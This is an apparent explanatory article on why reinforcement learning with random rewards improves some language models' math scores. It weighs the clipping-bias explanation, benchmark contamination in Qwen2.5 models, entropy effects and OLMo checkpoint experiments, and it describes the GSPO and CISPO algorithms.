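With random rewards, every response has an average advantage of zero, with or without division by the standard deviation. The average update on new samples is therefore zero, although individual updates still cause random drift. On later updates, clipping removes the gradient for positive advantages when the ratio is above 1.2, so the average push there is downward. It also removes the gradient for negative advantages when the ratio is below 0.8, so the average push there is upward.

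This normally pulls a token back toward its old probability. But for a token that started at 0.85, the downward push would begin only above 1.02, which is impossible for a probability, so only the upward push can affect it. According to this explanation, clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues adopted this explanation in a February 2026 revision of their abstract.

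The argument leaves out draws of the other tokens, which restore much of the balance. Suppose there are two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that advantages are ±1 and the step size is 1. If the common token rises to 0.93, the rare one's ratio falls to 0.7, and only its draws with positive advantages affect the update. Draws of the rare token then lower the common token's logit by 0.033 on average. If the common token instead falls to 0.87, the rare one's ratio rises to 1.3, only negative advantages count, and draws of the rare token raise the common token's logit by 0.057 on average. Clipping still favors the common token, but less than it would if only that token's own draws counted. The calculation also assumes that rewards are unrelated to the ratios, which stops being true once the program reuses a response.

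*Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by co-author Nathan Lambert, reports that tests without clipping supported the explanation. Their results varied more and showed little or no improvement on average.

### Contaminated test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the gains come mainly from test problems in Qwen's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could complete any problems from LiveMathBench, a newer set.

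They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, using 700 for training and 300 for validation. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

This account can be combined with the clipping explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that memorized answers consist of high-probability tokens, which clipping favors, while tokens in the ten-step problems typically have probabilities near 0.5, where updates can reach both clipping limits. They also found that the chat template used at the start of training lowered Qwen's initial score, so much of the apparent gain only restored the score the model had without the template.

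### Evidence against the clipping explanation

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with groups of 16 and ε set to 0.2. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of what Lambert described.

They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This is weaker evidence than the runs because, with random rewards, the unclipped part is mostly random drift, which a consistent bias eventually exceeds. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise in one update would equal the accumulated drift after about 290 updates.

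Chen and colleagues find a different role for clipping. Under random rewards, Qwen's entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in both cases. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that entropy fell under random rewards in three model families when the upper and lower clipping ranges were equal. Lower entropy helps only if the model's likely answers are right. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

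The gains weren't limited to Qwen models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Its base model shows signs of contamination too, so this result doesn't rule out memorization.

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit from random rewards because these rewards do less damage when most responses are correct. For a group of G responses, n of them correct, they define the damage as the total advantage that correct responses lose when random rewards replace true ones, before division by the standard deviation. The average damage is n(G − n)/G, which is 4 for 8 correct responses out of 16 and 1.75 for 14. But the correct responses' total advantage with true rewards is also n(G − n)/G, so their advantage under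 random rewards averages zero at every level of accuracy. This analysis can explain why training is less erratic for stronger models, but not why they improve.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with several algorithms. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, a method related to the natural gradient, but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model in one run and harmed it in another. In a simple problem with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted toward the one that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. These results are evidence of a bias toward likely actions, but they don't show that the bias reliably improves reasoning.

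### The starting model and the state of the dispute

*Probe with Participation Trophies* separates the effect of the model from that of the data. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. There were 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination, tested on newly generated math problems:

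| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Memorized test answers can't fully explain the gains, because scores also rose on new problems. The later checkpoint also gained more from the same responses and rewards, so response quality alone can't explain the difference. But the effect is smaller than the best runs suggest. A model at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so even undirected drift could raise the average.

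In another test, the prompts contained random tokens in place of math problems. With the math instruction still present, a later checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction also specified the answer format, so some of the gain may come from learning to follow that format.

*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The evidence that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards is stronger than the evidence that clipping caused Qwen's gains. Contamination makes MATH-500 a poor test of either claim for Qwen2.5 models.

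### GSPO and CISPO

Some newer algorithms change what the program clips. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response:

s = [π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]^(1/L)

where L is the number of tokens. *HISPO* (2026) describes this as the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the root, 200 tokens with ratios of 1.01 would give a ratio of 7.3. With it, the ratio is 1.01.

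A token with probability 0.01 is then no longer limited to 0.012. If one token in a 200-token response becomes five times as likely and the others stay the same, s is only 1.008. But once s passes the limit in the direction of the advantage, every token in the response loses its gradient. Clipping still restricts increases less for likely responses. If the tokens' probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.9, s cannot exceed 1.11, so an upper limit of 1.2 would have no effect.

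*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared versions of GSPO with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both. The versions' learning curves on Qwen3-30B-A3B mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's stability comes from the clipping.

CISPO keeps a ratio for each token but clips only the weight. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced it after finding that some tokens lost their gradient after the first update on a batch. Its update is

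clip(ρ) × A × ∇log π_θ

where the program treats clip(ρ) as a fixed number. With an upper limit of 1.2, a well-scored token at a ratio of 2 gets a weight of 1.2A, whereas PPO gives it no gradient. As Lambert notes, every token keeps contributing, so a rare token can continue to rise within the same batch. The cost is a slight bias, because the clipped ratio no longer fully corrects for the old samples. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still uses CISPO, with an upper limit on the weight and a lower limit of zero.

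CISPO clips the same way whether the advantage is positive or negative. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages therefore cancel on average the first time the program uses each response, even when the ratio is outside the limits. Training the same model with CISPO and with GRPO on random rewards would thus directly test the clipping explanation.
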